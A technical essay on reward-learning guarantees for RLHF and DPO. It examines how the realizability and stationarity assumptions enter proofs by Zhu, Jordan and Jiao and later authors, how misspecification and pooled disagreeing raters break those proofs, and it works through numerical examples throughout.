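# Realizability and stationarity in reward-learning guarantees, and how RLHF violates them

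## What a reward-learning guarantee promises and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it because choosing between two answers is quicker and cheaper than writing an ideal one. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and it has since become a standard stage in building assistants.

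RLHF developers cannot directly observe how much a person values a response, so they estimate a numerical score, the reward, that would explain the person's choices between responses. In recent years, theorists have proved guarantees for this statistical inference. These theorems bound how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one, given a certain number of comparisons, and the bound usually shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate. The two assumptions that matter most here are realizability and stationarity. Realizability means that the true reward belongs to the class of functions the reward model can represent. Stationarity means that the process producing the data, including the raters' standards and the environment, does not change over time. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, and how much this matters depends on how the proof uses each one.

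### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate human demonstrations. Theorists treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and call the starting model the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the steps that follow.

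The developer first collects comparisons by sampling prompts, generating two or more responses to each, usually from the reference policy, and asking a human rater which is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, and that choice is one data point.

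The second step is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is often the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs this number. The reward model is meant to approximate the true reward, r*, a function assumed to score responses as the rater really values them.

In the third step a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher with the reward model. With nothing to hold it back, this process would drive the policy toward whatever responses the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference policy, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each prompt x the policy π maximizes

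E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response that π generates, π_ref is the reference policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is too weak, training can run into overoptimization, the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while the true reward falls.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy without a separate reward model. For any reward r, the best policy under the objective above is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Solving for the reward gives τ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so the developer can write the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy and fit the policy to the choices directly. DPO still has an implicit reward and still relies on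 the assumption about how raters choose.

### From percentages to reward differences

In most of this literature that assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Under it, the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₀ is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

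If two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each 50% of the time. They choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when the difference is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 99.3% when it is 5. The reward difference can also be calculated from the choice probability p, as the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If raters chose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time, its reward would be higher by about 1. This calculation depends on raters being inconsistent. If they always picked the better answer, the data would show how the answers rank but not how far apart their rewards are.

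The percentages must also be consistent with each other. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference implies a reward difference of 1, so A's reward must exceed C's by 2, and raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 80% of the time, no assignment of rewards reproduces all three percentages. This is called misspecification, a term that covers failures of both realizability and the assumed model of how raters choose.

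Finite data make estimates of reward differences imprecise, especially when the differences are large. With 100 comparisons of a pair whose true difference is 1, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.23. If the true difference is 5, the standard error is about 1.2, because almost all the choices go the same way and a difference of 6 would have produced nearly the same data.

With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the developer knows every difference in reward exactly. Comparisons reveal only these differences, as Liu and colleagues point out, because adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no choice probability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats the sequential case, where the rater compares whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions)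 by their return, the total reward along the way. In that case, comparisons determine returns up to a constant. The constant doesn't change which response is best, and it cancels from the closed-form solution of the KL-penalized objective. Theorists use the term identifiability to mean that unlimited data would determine the true reward, up to differences that do not matter.

Two conditions are easy to overlook. The rater must see everything about the response or trajectory that affects its reward. The raters' noise level must also be known, because the Bradley-Terry formula as written sets the scale of reward. If raters were noisier by some unknown factor, the data would determine rewards only up to that factor, which matters once the developer weighs reward against a KL penalty.

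### The theorem of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

Identifiability concerns the limit of infinite data. The standard result for finite data is in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), and much later work follows its pattern.

A feature vector φ(x, y), a list of d numbers, describes each prompt-response pair. In a language model these would be the activations just below the last layer; Liu and colleagues give d = 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. The features are known and fixed. The reward is linear in them, r_θ(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where θ is a vector of d weights. Realizability is the assumption that the true reward is one of these functions, with weights θ*. Feature vectors have length at most L and weight vectors length at most B, and the weights sum to zero, a normalization for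 identifiability. Prompts come from one fixed distribution ρ. The rater chooses between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model with weights θ*. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that makes the observed choices most probable. A developer computes it by minimizing the usual loss on comparisons.

Write z_i for the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i, and Σ for the average of the matrices z_i z_iᵀ over the n comparisons. The first part of the result concerns the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

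‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a universal constant. (When Σ is not invertible, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to it, and a matching term λB² under the root.) The norm on the left has a plain meaning. Its square is the average, over the comparisons in the dataset, of the squared error in the estimated reward difference. The bound therefore concerns accuracy on the pairs the developer has already collected. For d = 4,096 and δ = 5%, the square root is about 0.20 at 100,000 comparisons and 0.10 at 400,000: four times the data for half the error.

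The factor γ is the logistic function's smallest slope over the permitted range of reward differences, 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). (The printed lemma has LB in the exponents, but the proof gives 2LB.) It is the general form of the blurring described above. If rewards can differ by at most 2, 1/γ is about 9.5; for 4 it is about 57, and for 6 about 405. Since the required n grows with the square of 1/γ, widening the range from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 35. This is a worst-case factor, and actual errors may be much smaller.

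The second part concerns the policy. The suboptimality gap, also called regret, is the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the learned one, averaged over prompts from ρ. For a policy that the developer selects "pessimistically", in a sense that needs some explaining below, the gap is, with the same probability, at most

(C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v)‖.

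Here π*(x) is the best response to x, and v is a reference vector the developer can choose freely. The last factor measures coverage, the extent to which the comparison data include responses like those the trained policy will produce. It is small if the data vary a lot along the feature directions in which the best responses differ from the reference, and large if they vary little. As long as this factor stays bounded, the gap shrinks like 1/√n, so the method is consistent, meaning that it converges to the right answer as the data grow without limit. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so in the worst case no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

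### The proof, and where each assumption enters

The first step of the argument is that the loss at θ̂ is no greater than the loss at θ*, because θ̂ minimizes the loss over all permitted weight vectors and θ* is one of them. This step already requires realizability, since there would be no θ* if the true reward lay outside the class. One could instead bound the distance from θ̂ to the best-fitting weights, but the distance from those weights to the true reward, the approximation error, does not depend on n.

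Next comes curvature. At every permitted θ, the loss curves upward along any direction u by at least γ times the average of (u · z_i)². Only the bounds L and B go into this. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ*. Combining curvature with the first step gives, up to a constant,

γ ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*) · Δ,

where ∇ℓ(θ*) is the slope of the loss at the true weights. If that slope is small, the estimate must be close to the truth.

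So everything hangs on the slope, and this is the step that contains most of the assumptions about people. Let o_i be 1 if the rater chose the first response in comparison i and 0 otherwise, and let V_i = o_i − σ(θ* · z_i), the label minus its predicted probability. The slope is then minus the average of V_i z_i. If the Bradley-Terry model with weights θ* generated every label, each V_i has mean zero, and the slope is pure noise that averages out. Suppose instead that the rater behind comparison i judges by weights θ_i of her own. The mean of V_i becomes

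σ(θ_i · z_i) − σ(θ* · z_i).

More data does not reduce this quantity, and it drops out of the average only if differences between raters happen to cancel. The algebra is the same whether θ_i varies because raters differ or because one rater's standard drifted while the developer was collecting labels. This step of the proof therefore assumes one fixed rater standard. It also relies on realizability a second time, since θ* · z_i has to be the true reward difference.

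The average must also converge to its mean of zero at a known rate. Zhu and colleagues use a tail bound for quadratic forms in independent, bounded variables to show that the squared size of the slope, in the norm dual to Σ, is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. Roughly, each of the d feature directions contributes one unit of noise, and the log(1/δ) term is added so that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The labels must be independent of each other, given the pairs. If every judgement appeared ten times in the dataset, for example, n would be ten times larger but the dataset would contain no more information. The developer can pick the pairs in any way that does not depend on the labels.

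InstructGPT's data have a mild version of this problem. Its labellers ranked K responses at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which are not independent. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for this procedure, but its n counts rankings, so a ranking of nine responses adds one to n even though it yields 36 pairs.

Substituting the noise bound into the curvature inequality and solving for ‖Δ‖ completes the proof of the first part of the theorem. This part does not use coverage, which matters only when we move from errors in the weights to errors in the estimated values of policies. Let u be a policy's average feature vector minus v. The error in the policy's estimated value is Δ · u, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is at most ‖Δ‖_Σ times ‖Σ^(−1/2) u‖. The first factor is already bounded, but the second can be arbitrarily large.

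The same step relies on stationarity again, because the gap is defined using the same ρ and θ* that produced the comparisons. If users later send different kinds of prompts or value different things, the data the model is used on will differ from the data it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. The inequality still holds, but it bounds the gap for the old prompts and values, which is no longer the relevant one.

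### How a policy can fail when the reward is realizable

A reward model with vanishing error need not yield a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example that has one prompt and four responses, here labelled A to D. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

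The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. A and B differ only in the second feature, and B and C only in the first, so the estimate of the first weight depends on one human judgement. B is worse than C by 1, so the rater prefers B with probability 27%. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and the estimated rewards of A and B exceed those of C and D. The greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then picks A or B and gets at least 1.0 less reward than it would from D. The published calculation multiplies 0.26 by a loss of 1, then by one half to allow for chance variation among the A–B comparisons. The result is 0.13, which is the basis for the claim that the expected gap is at least 0.1 at every sample size.

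All the assumptions about the reward and the rater hold in this example. The reward is linear in known features, a single rater judges by a fixed standard, and the labels are independent. The estimation error also goes to zero as guaranteed, because the direction with the bad estimate accounts for only 1/n of Σ. The problem is coverage. A and B appear in nearly every comparison, but they appear against each other, and only a single judgement connects them to C and D. Comparison data must cover the differences between responses, so a response can appear in most comparisons and still have an almost unknown rank.

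The example holds at every sample size because the dataset contains only one B–C comparison however large n is, so B–C pairs make up a smaller share of the data as n grows. If they made up a constant 1%, 10,000 comparisons would include 100 of them, the chance that B wins most of those would be negligible, and the greedy policy would do well. The example proves that n alone is the wrong measure of how much a developer knows, but more data of the right kind could still help.

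Pessimism fixes the problem without new data. The developer considers all weight vectors within the error bound around θ̂ and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them assigns. For linear rewards, this score is the estimated value minus a penalty equal to the error bound times the policy's coverage factor. In the example, taking v = 0, the penalty for D shrinks like 1/√n. For A and B, the coverage factor grows like √n, which exactly offsets the shrinking error bound, so their penalty stays large and outweighs the inflated estimate. The developer therefore chooses C, at a loss of 0.1, or D if there is enough data.

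If the true weights lie in the confidence set, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The learned policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the best policy's pessimistic value. That bound is below the best policy's true value by at most twice the best policy's penalty. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy, whereas a greedy developer needs coverage of every response that an overestimated reward could rank first. Zhu and colleagues simulated the four-response example with n from 10 to 500, repeating it 100 times at each size. The weight estimates converged and the pessimistic policy's gap vanished, but the greedy policy stayed bad.

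Nobody can compute the confidence set directly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty has a similar effect because it keeps the policy near responses that the comparisons cover, and they present their theorem as a rationale for the penalty. I treat this as an analogy, because a KL penalty grows with distance from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is uncertain there.

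### Trained features and larger function classes

The theorem departs most obviously from practice in its first line, which fixes the features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT could train the features further during reward learning, and say they keep the features fixed to simplify the analysis. Liu and colleagues say that current systems normally train all the reward model's parameters together. When the features are also trained, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters.

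An appendix to the 2023 paper covers nonlinear rewards. If the true reward is in the class, the true parameters still minimize the loss on infinite data. But the finite-sample bound has an extra term, proportional to the curvature of the reward function in its parameters, that does not vanish as n grows. Zhu and colleagues left open how to remove it.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around the problem by not measuring error in parameters at all. Their reward class can be any set of bounded functions, neural networks included, and their rewards can apply to whole trajectories. The algorithm finds the maximum-likelihood reward, keeps every function in the class whose likelihood is nearly as high, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over that set, relative to a reference distribution of trajectories.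 The gap to a target policy is then at most of order

C_r · κ · √(log(N/δ)/n).

Here κ has the same role as 1/γ, and N is a bracketing number, which counts the functions needed to approximate the whole class to within 1/n. For linear rewards, log N is about d, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound reduces to the earlier one. The coverage factor C_r is the largest ratio, over the functions in the class, of a function's average error on the target policy to its typical error on the data. It has to be finite only for the target policy.

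The guarantee therefore doesn't need linearity, but it does need realizability, which Zhan and colleagues state as an explicit assumption. They also assume that the trajectory pairs are independent draws from fixed distributions, that a single r* generates all preferences, and that the function linking reward differences to choice probabilities is known. A richer class makes realizability more plausible but raises N, so the developer needs more comparisons. The worst-case step is also intractable in general, so practical versions have to approximate it.

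Zhan and colleagues also show that in tasks with many steps, learning from comparisons of whole trajectories requires stronger coverage than ordinary reinforcement learning often does. Ordinary reinforcement learning often requires only that the data contain each individual step of the target policy reasonably often. They construct cases with this per-step coverage in which the gap stays bounded away from zero for any amount of data. Coverage of whole trajectories suffices, but it can be exponentially harder to achieve. If each step of a ten-step trajectory is twice as frequent under the target policy as in the data, the whole trajectory is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as frequent.

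### What guarantees assume in 2026

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that papers up to 2025 extended this framework to DPO and related methods. They use a different approach, objecting that the older analyses need coverage conditions that high-dimensional features rarely satisfy and treat policy training as an exact maximization when it is a long run of gradient steps.

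Their analysis relies on algorithmic stability. A training procedure is stable if swapping one prompt in the training set barely changes the objective the resulting policy achieves on any prompt, and a stable procedure performs about as well on new prompts as on old ones. Li and colleagues show that KL-regularized policy training is stable when the features that occur in training span the features of all possible responses, up to a remainder of order at most 1/n, where n is the number of prompts. The suboptimality gap is then of order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on d. Gradient ascent over T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/4), and stochastic gradient ascent, which is closer to practice, adds one of order T^(−1/8). Matching the 1/√n rate therefore takes about n² steps for gradient ascent and n⁴ for the stochastic version. With 1,000 prompts, that is a million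 and a trillion steps, ignoring constants, so the stochastic figure has little bearing on real training runs. Their experiments are simulations in up to 32 dimensions.

Li and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in fixed features and that the true reward belongs to this class. Their analysis has no raters, because it also assumes that the true reward of every response is available during training, so nothing has to be inferred from comparisons. This makes the analysis less realistic about where the reward comes from, although it is more realistic about optimization.

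| | Zhu and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward class | Linear, fixed features | Any class of limited complexity | Linear, fixed features |
| True reward in the class | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Source of the reward | Bradley-Terry comparisons, one r* | Comparisons with a known link function, one r* | True rewards, given directly |
| Coverage | Best policy | Target policy | Nearly the whole feature space |
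| Change in raters or prompts | None | None | None |

This is only one recent theorem, and other work from the past two years may relax its conditions. However, the survey by Liu and colleagues also suggests that such conditions are common. It describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous across annotators, but follows the usual practice of writing the standard likelihood with a single reward function r for all of them. Li and colleagues warn in their impact statement that people who apply such bounds in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification could underestimate alignment errors.

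## A reward model that cannot represent the true reward

The mildest way to break the guarantee is to make the class of reward functions too small while changing nothing else. One rater still judges by a fixed r*, the Bradley-Terry model still describes her choices, and prompts still come from one distribution, but no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces r*. This would happen, for example, if the rater cared whether a cited court case exists and the reward model's features did not record this.

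### What maximum likelihood converges to

There are now no true weights for the estimate to approach, but it still converges. Take one pair of responses. Let p be the probability that the rater prefers the first, and q the probability that the reward model implies. The expected loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p), the entropy of the rater's choice, does not depend on the model. Minimizing the average loss therefore means minimizing the average KL divergence between the rater's choice probabilities and the model's. In the limit, maximum likelihood picks the member of the class that is closest to the truth in this sense. The econometrician Halbert White set out the general theory in 1982. (This divergence compares choice probabilities. It is separate from the penalty that keeps a policy near the reference policy.)

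Much of the proof by Zhu and colleagues still works if we replace θ* with the limiting weights, θ†. The label errors no longer have mean zero on each pair, but when θ† lies inside the permitted range, their products with the feature differences still average to zero, because that is the condition for a minimum. The noise bound then applies as before, and the estimate approaches θ† at the usual 1/√n rate, so more data makes the developer more certain of the wrong reward. Pessimism does not help, because the confidence set shrinks around θ† and never contains r*, so the worst value over the set is no longer a lower bound on a policy's true value.

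A fit that is close in KL divergence can be far off in reward. If the true reward difference is 5 and the model fits 8, the implied choice probability rises from 99.3% to 99.97%, and the KL divergence is about 0.014. If the true difference is 0 and the model fits 3, the divergence is about 0.86, roughly 60 times as large for the same error in reward. The reward that the fit converges to also depends on which pairs the developer collects, because the divergence is averaged over those pairs. If the true reward were realizable, any mix of pairs with adequate coverage would lead to r*.

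*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two good responses of reward r and a bad one of reward 0. The bad response's features lie exactly halfway between those of the good ones, so a linear reward model must give it the average of their scores. Any weights that put one good response above the bad one put the other below it by the same amount. The best fit scores all three equally, however large r is. With r = 5, the rater prefers either good response to the bad one 99.3% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 50%. Training a policy on this constant reward returns the reference policy, which is uniform here, so the bad response appears a third of the time even with unlimited data.

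### The cost of being off by ε

Suppose the fitted reward r̂ is within ε of r* for every response. Let y* be the truly best response to a prompt and ŷ the one that r̂ ranks first. Then

r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − ε ≥ r̂(y*) − ε ≥ r*(y*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because r̂ ranks ŷ first, and the outer steps each use the error bound once. The loss is therefore at most 2ε. The loss nearly reaches this bound if two responses have true rewards of 1.00 and 0.81 and the model scores them 0.90 and 0.91. Each score is off by 0.10, so the bound is 0.20. The policy picks the second response, and the loss is 0.19.

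The loss arises because the two errors have opposite signs. If both scores had been 0.10 too low, the ranking would have been right. We can therefore add any constant to each prompt's scores before measuring ε.

The 2ε bound also holds for the KL-penalized objective, since the penalty is the same under either reward. If the policy class is unrestricted, that objective also has a bound of ε²/(2τ). When ε and τ are both 0.1, the second bound is 0.05 and the first is 0.20, so a strong penalty greatly limits the loss that small reward errors can cause. When τ is below ε/4, 2ε is the smaller bound.

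### RLHF and DPO with a misspecified reward

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, put this constant into a full guarantee and compare RLHF with DPO. Their rewards are linear in d_R features. Their policies are log-linear in d_P features, meaning that log-probabilities are linear in the features up to normalization. They assume that some function in the reward class is within ε of r* everywhere. Leaving out coverage factors, constants on the statistical terms and logarithms, Theorems 6.1 and 6.2 bound the suboptimality gap by

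RLHF: D + √(d_R/n) + 2ε,

DPO: D + d_P/(τn) + min{2ε, O(τ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_τ))}.

Here π_τ is the best policy under the penalized objective and π_θ is its log-linear approximation. The term D appears because training includes a penalty while the gap counts only true reward, and it is at most τ times the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. If the developer lowers τ in proportion to 1/√n and the divergences stay bounded, every term in the DPO bound goes to zero, while the 2ε term in the RLHF bound remains.

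The proof for the RLHF half has a problem. Nika and colleagues split the error into the distance from r* to the best function in the class, meaning the one with the smallest maximum error, and the distance from that function to the fitted one. They apply their theorem for realizable rewards to the second distance. But the labels come from r*, which is outside the class, and maximum likelihood converges to the function closest in KL divergence, which need not be the one with the smallest maximum error.

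A small example shows how far apart the two can be. The reward model scores a response as a constant plus a slope times one feature, t.

| Response | t | True reward | Smallest maximum error (slope 0.05) | Fit to A–B comparisons (slope −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.20 |

The class contains a function within 0.05 of the truth, so 2ε is 0.10. If the developer compares only A with B, maximum likelihood fits the difference in reward between them exactly but ranks C last, and the developer loses 0.50. If the true reward were realizable, these comparisons would be enough, because they determine the slope and the slope determines C's rank. Under misspecification the developer also needs comparisons that involve C, and adding more comparisons of A with B does not help. If more than about 1% of the pairs compare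 A with C, the fitted slope turns positive and C ranks first.

A weaker bound still holds. The fitted function's average KL divergence is no greater than that of the function within ε of the true reward, which is at most ε²/2. Because the logistic loss has curvature of at least γ, the fitted reward differences have a root-mean-square error of at most ε/√γ on the collected pairs, or about 3.1ε if rewards differ by at most 2. Extending this bound to other responses multiplies it by a coverage factor, as in the realizable theorem. The permanent loss is therefore of order ε times coverage, which can be much more than 2ε.

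The DPO half depends on the divergence staying bounded as τ falls. The quantity τ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_τ) equals the gap in penalized reward between π_τ and π_θ, so it goes to zero only if the policy class contains nearly optimal policies at low τ. Suppose two responses differ by 1 in reward and the class can put at most 95% probability on the better one. The divergence then grows like 0.05/τ, so τ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_τ) approaches 0.05.

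In the main text, Nika and colleagues go further and assume that π_τ is log-linear, although their appendix says that this is not guaranteed. If both π_τ and the reference policy are log-linear, the identity behind DPO makes r* a linear function of the policy's features, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO then has no misspecification error, and it beats RLHF in this setting because the true reward can be expressed with the policy's features but not with the reward model's.

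Shi and colleagues make the dependence on the two classes explicit. They allow general classes, assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and measure success by the penalized objective.

| True reward in reward class | Best policy in policy class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
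| No | No | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

The three-response example above belongs to the third row. If the halfway constraint applies to the policy instead of the reward model, the example belongs to the second. RLHF then learns the reward correctly, and at low τ its policy favours one of the two good responses, which pushes the bad one's probability toward zero. DPO has to fit the choices through the constrained policy, and the same symmetry keeps that policy uniform.

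In the third row, both papers find that DPO has the advantage. The other theorems by Nika and colleagues belong to the first row, so their only comparison under misspecification favours DPO. Shi and colleagues also cover the second and fourth rows, where RLHF can do better, so they find that neither method is better in general. When the classes match, RLHF's learned reward and DPO's implicit reward are the same function and both methods end with the same policy, so any difference between their bounds does not reflect a difference between the policies. The papers also measure success differently. Nika and colleagues count only true reward, so the developer can lower τ freely. Shi and colleagues include the penalty in the objective, so lowering τ would change the task.

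It is unclear which row describes practice. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests the third. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must choose each token according to the value of what might follow it, and that value depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. A policy is therefore more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

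They tested the second and third rows with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat an online version of DPO that collects comparisons during training. When they replaced the true reward with a model in which only the last block and the output layer were trainable, DPO won. The second result is weaker evidence about misspecification, because the replacement was also learned from finite data.

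### Whether the constant is small enough to ignore

Reward models are large networks, which can approximate a very wide range of functions. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze policies trained on comparisons. They allow for an approximation error and remark that a small one "is expected" for overparameterized networks.

The argument can be strengthened, because the 2ε loss is a worst case that requires errors of opposite sign on the best response and the one chosen instead. A KL penalty reduces the loss further. Statistical error is also usually the larger problem. In the earlier example with 100,000 comparisons, the square-root term was about 0.20 before constants, so an approximation error of 0.01 would make no visible difference. On this view, a developer should choose the largest class the data can support and stop worrying about realizability.

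I find this plausible for typical responses, but the usual measures can't confirm it. The true reward is not observable, and accuracy on held-out comparisons mixes the model's errors with the rater's inconsistency. If every pair differed by 1 in reward, a perfect model would predict 73% of choices, so a score of 73% could come from a perfect model or from one that fails on some more predictable pairs. Collecting many judgements of the same pair would separate model error from rater inconsistency, but distinguishing a reward difference of 0.1 from zero at two standard errors takes about 1,600 judgements, even if they all follow one standard.

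A good fit to the training data is no evidence that a reward model can represent the true reward either. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) prove a guarantee for maximizing one group's reward while keeping another's above a minimum. They make the standard assumption that both rewards are linear in a fixed, known set of features, which may come from a frozen neural network. They note that fitting a linear output layer, or head, to these features does not establish realizability, because the procedure returns some weights whether or not the true reward is linear in the features. A linear head can even reproduce any set of labels perfectly if there are fewer comparisons than features and the feature differences are linearly independent. Latham and Moharrami add that the confidence bound does not automatically cover networks whose layers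 are all trained together, and that the approximation error need not vanish with more preference data.

The 2ε bound in this defence also requires ε to hold for every response the policy might produce, whereas a held-out test measures only the average error on responses like those in the dataset. A model with an average error of 0.01 could be exact on 99.9% of responses and off by 10 on the rest. That would barely affect the test result, but a policy optimized for high scores could end up producing mostly the responses with large errors, and the problem gets worse with more optimization.

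Shi and colleagues work out that, if the policy class were rich enough to follow the learned reward exactly, a developer would want to minimize the squared error in reward differences, averaged over pairs of responses from the resulting policy. Maximum likelihood instead matches choice probabilities on pairs from the dataset. Both criteria lead to r* when the reward is realizable and coverage is adequate. But if the reward class is too small to contain r*, they can favour different functions, and the likelihood criterion does not account for which errors the policy will exploit.

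### Reward models that learn their features

A reward model that adjusts its features during training might learn features it initially lacks. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) analyses a simple case in which this works. The input is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the true reward is a polynomial, bounded above, of the input's component along one hidden direction. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of N neurons. Training first adjusts the neurons' directions, giving more weight to samples with high reward, then freezes those directions and fits the output weights by regression.

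In the first stage, with high probability, a constant fraction of the neurons align with the hidden direction. Training weights each sample by e^(y/β), where y is the observed reward, and the temperature β must be above a threshold that doesn't depend on d. With a lower β, training could concentrate on a few misleading high-reward samples before the network has found the direction. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with d, at a rate that depends on the shape of the reward. So a network can learn a missing feature from data, which a linear model on fixed features cannot do.

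The second stage leaves an approximation error proportional to 1/N plus the remaining misalignment of the neurons. Higuchi and colleagues bound the effect of this error on the final policy, and the bound grows as the policy's temperature τ falls. If the reward has an ordinary quadratic peak, the approximation term is proportional to τ^(−1.75), so halving τ multiplies it by about 3.4. The bound also includes a coverage factor that depends on τ. When the regression weights come from an imperfect learned reward instead of the observed one, the general bound is much worse. With ten relevant directions, halving τ multiplies the approximation term by 64.

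This result differs from the 2ε bound, which holds at every temperature, and from the advice to improve DPO by lowering τ, again because the error is measured differently. Higuchi and colleagues control an average squared error, but a policy at low temperature concentrates on a small set of high-scoring responses, where the error may be far above average. Their remedy is to lower the temperature only as far as the learning error allows, and so accept a less sharply optimized policy when the network is small or the data are few.

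Their result assumes more favourable conditions than those in RLHF. The network is trained on noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons, the inputs are Gaussian, and the neurons' polynomials are of at least the same degree as the true reward, so a wide enough network with well-aligned neurons can approximate it closely. If the reward depended on something the input does not contain, such as whether a cited case exists, adding neurons or samples would not remove the resulting error.

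## Raters who disagree, treated as one rater

In ordinary RLHF, developers pool comparisons from many raters. The reward model takes the prompt and the response as input, but not the rater's identity. If raters value responses differently, there is no single r* for the model to represent. Even if each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled comparisons may not fit any scalar reward, however large the network.

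Suppose half the raters are indifferent among three responses, and the other half give A, B and C rewards of 0, 4 and 8.

| Comparison | Indifferent half | Other half | Pool | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 50% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| C over B | 50% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| C over A | 50% | 99.97% | 75.0% | 1.10 |

The first two rows imply a reward difference of 2.10 between C and A, so the pool should choose C over A 89% of the time. But the rate can't exceed 75%, however strongly the others prefer C, because half the raters are indifferent.

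With equal numbers of each comparison, maximum likelihood gives the responses rewards of 0, 0.74 and 1.48. The raters' average rewards are 0, 2 and 4, so the ranking is right but the differences are 2.7 times too small. A policy trained on this reward behaves as if the KL penalty were 2.7 times stronger. The problem would be hard to detect from the training loss, which is about 0.58 per comparison when the lowest possible value is 0.57.

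### Cycles and richer features

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a simple test for this failure, which is to sum the log-odds around a loop of three responses (B over A, C over B, then A over C). Under any scalar reward, the differences cancel, so the sum is zero. Here it is 1.05 + 1.05 − 1.10 = 1.00.

In one example, the pool prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no reward can predict the winner of all three comparisons. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), some reward gets every majority right if and only if there is no such cycle. The pool in the table has none, so a reward can reproduce its majorities but not its percentages. In that paper's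 model, raters have random rankings, and with three or more raters the probability of at least one cycle quickly approaches one as the number of responses grows. However, a cycle does little harm if the policy would never give the responses in it.

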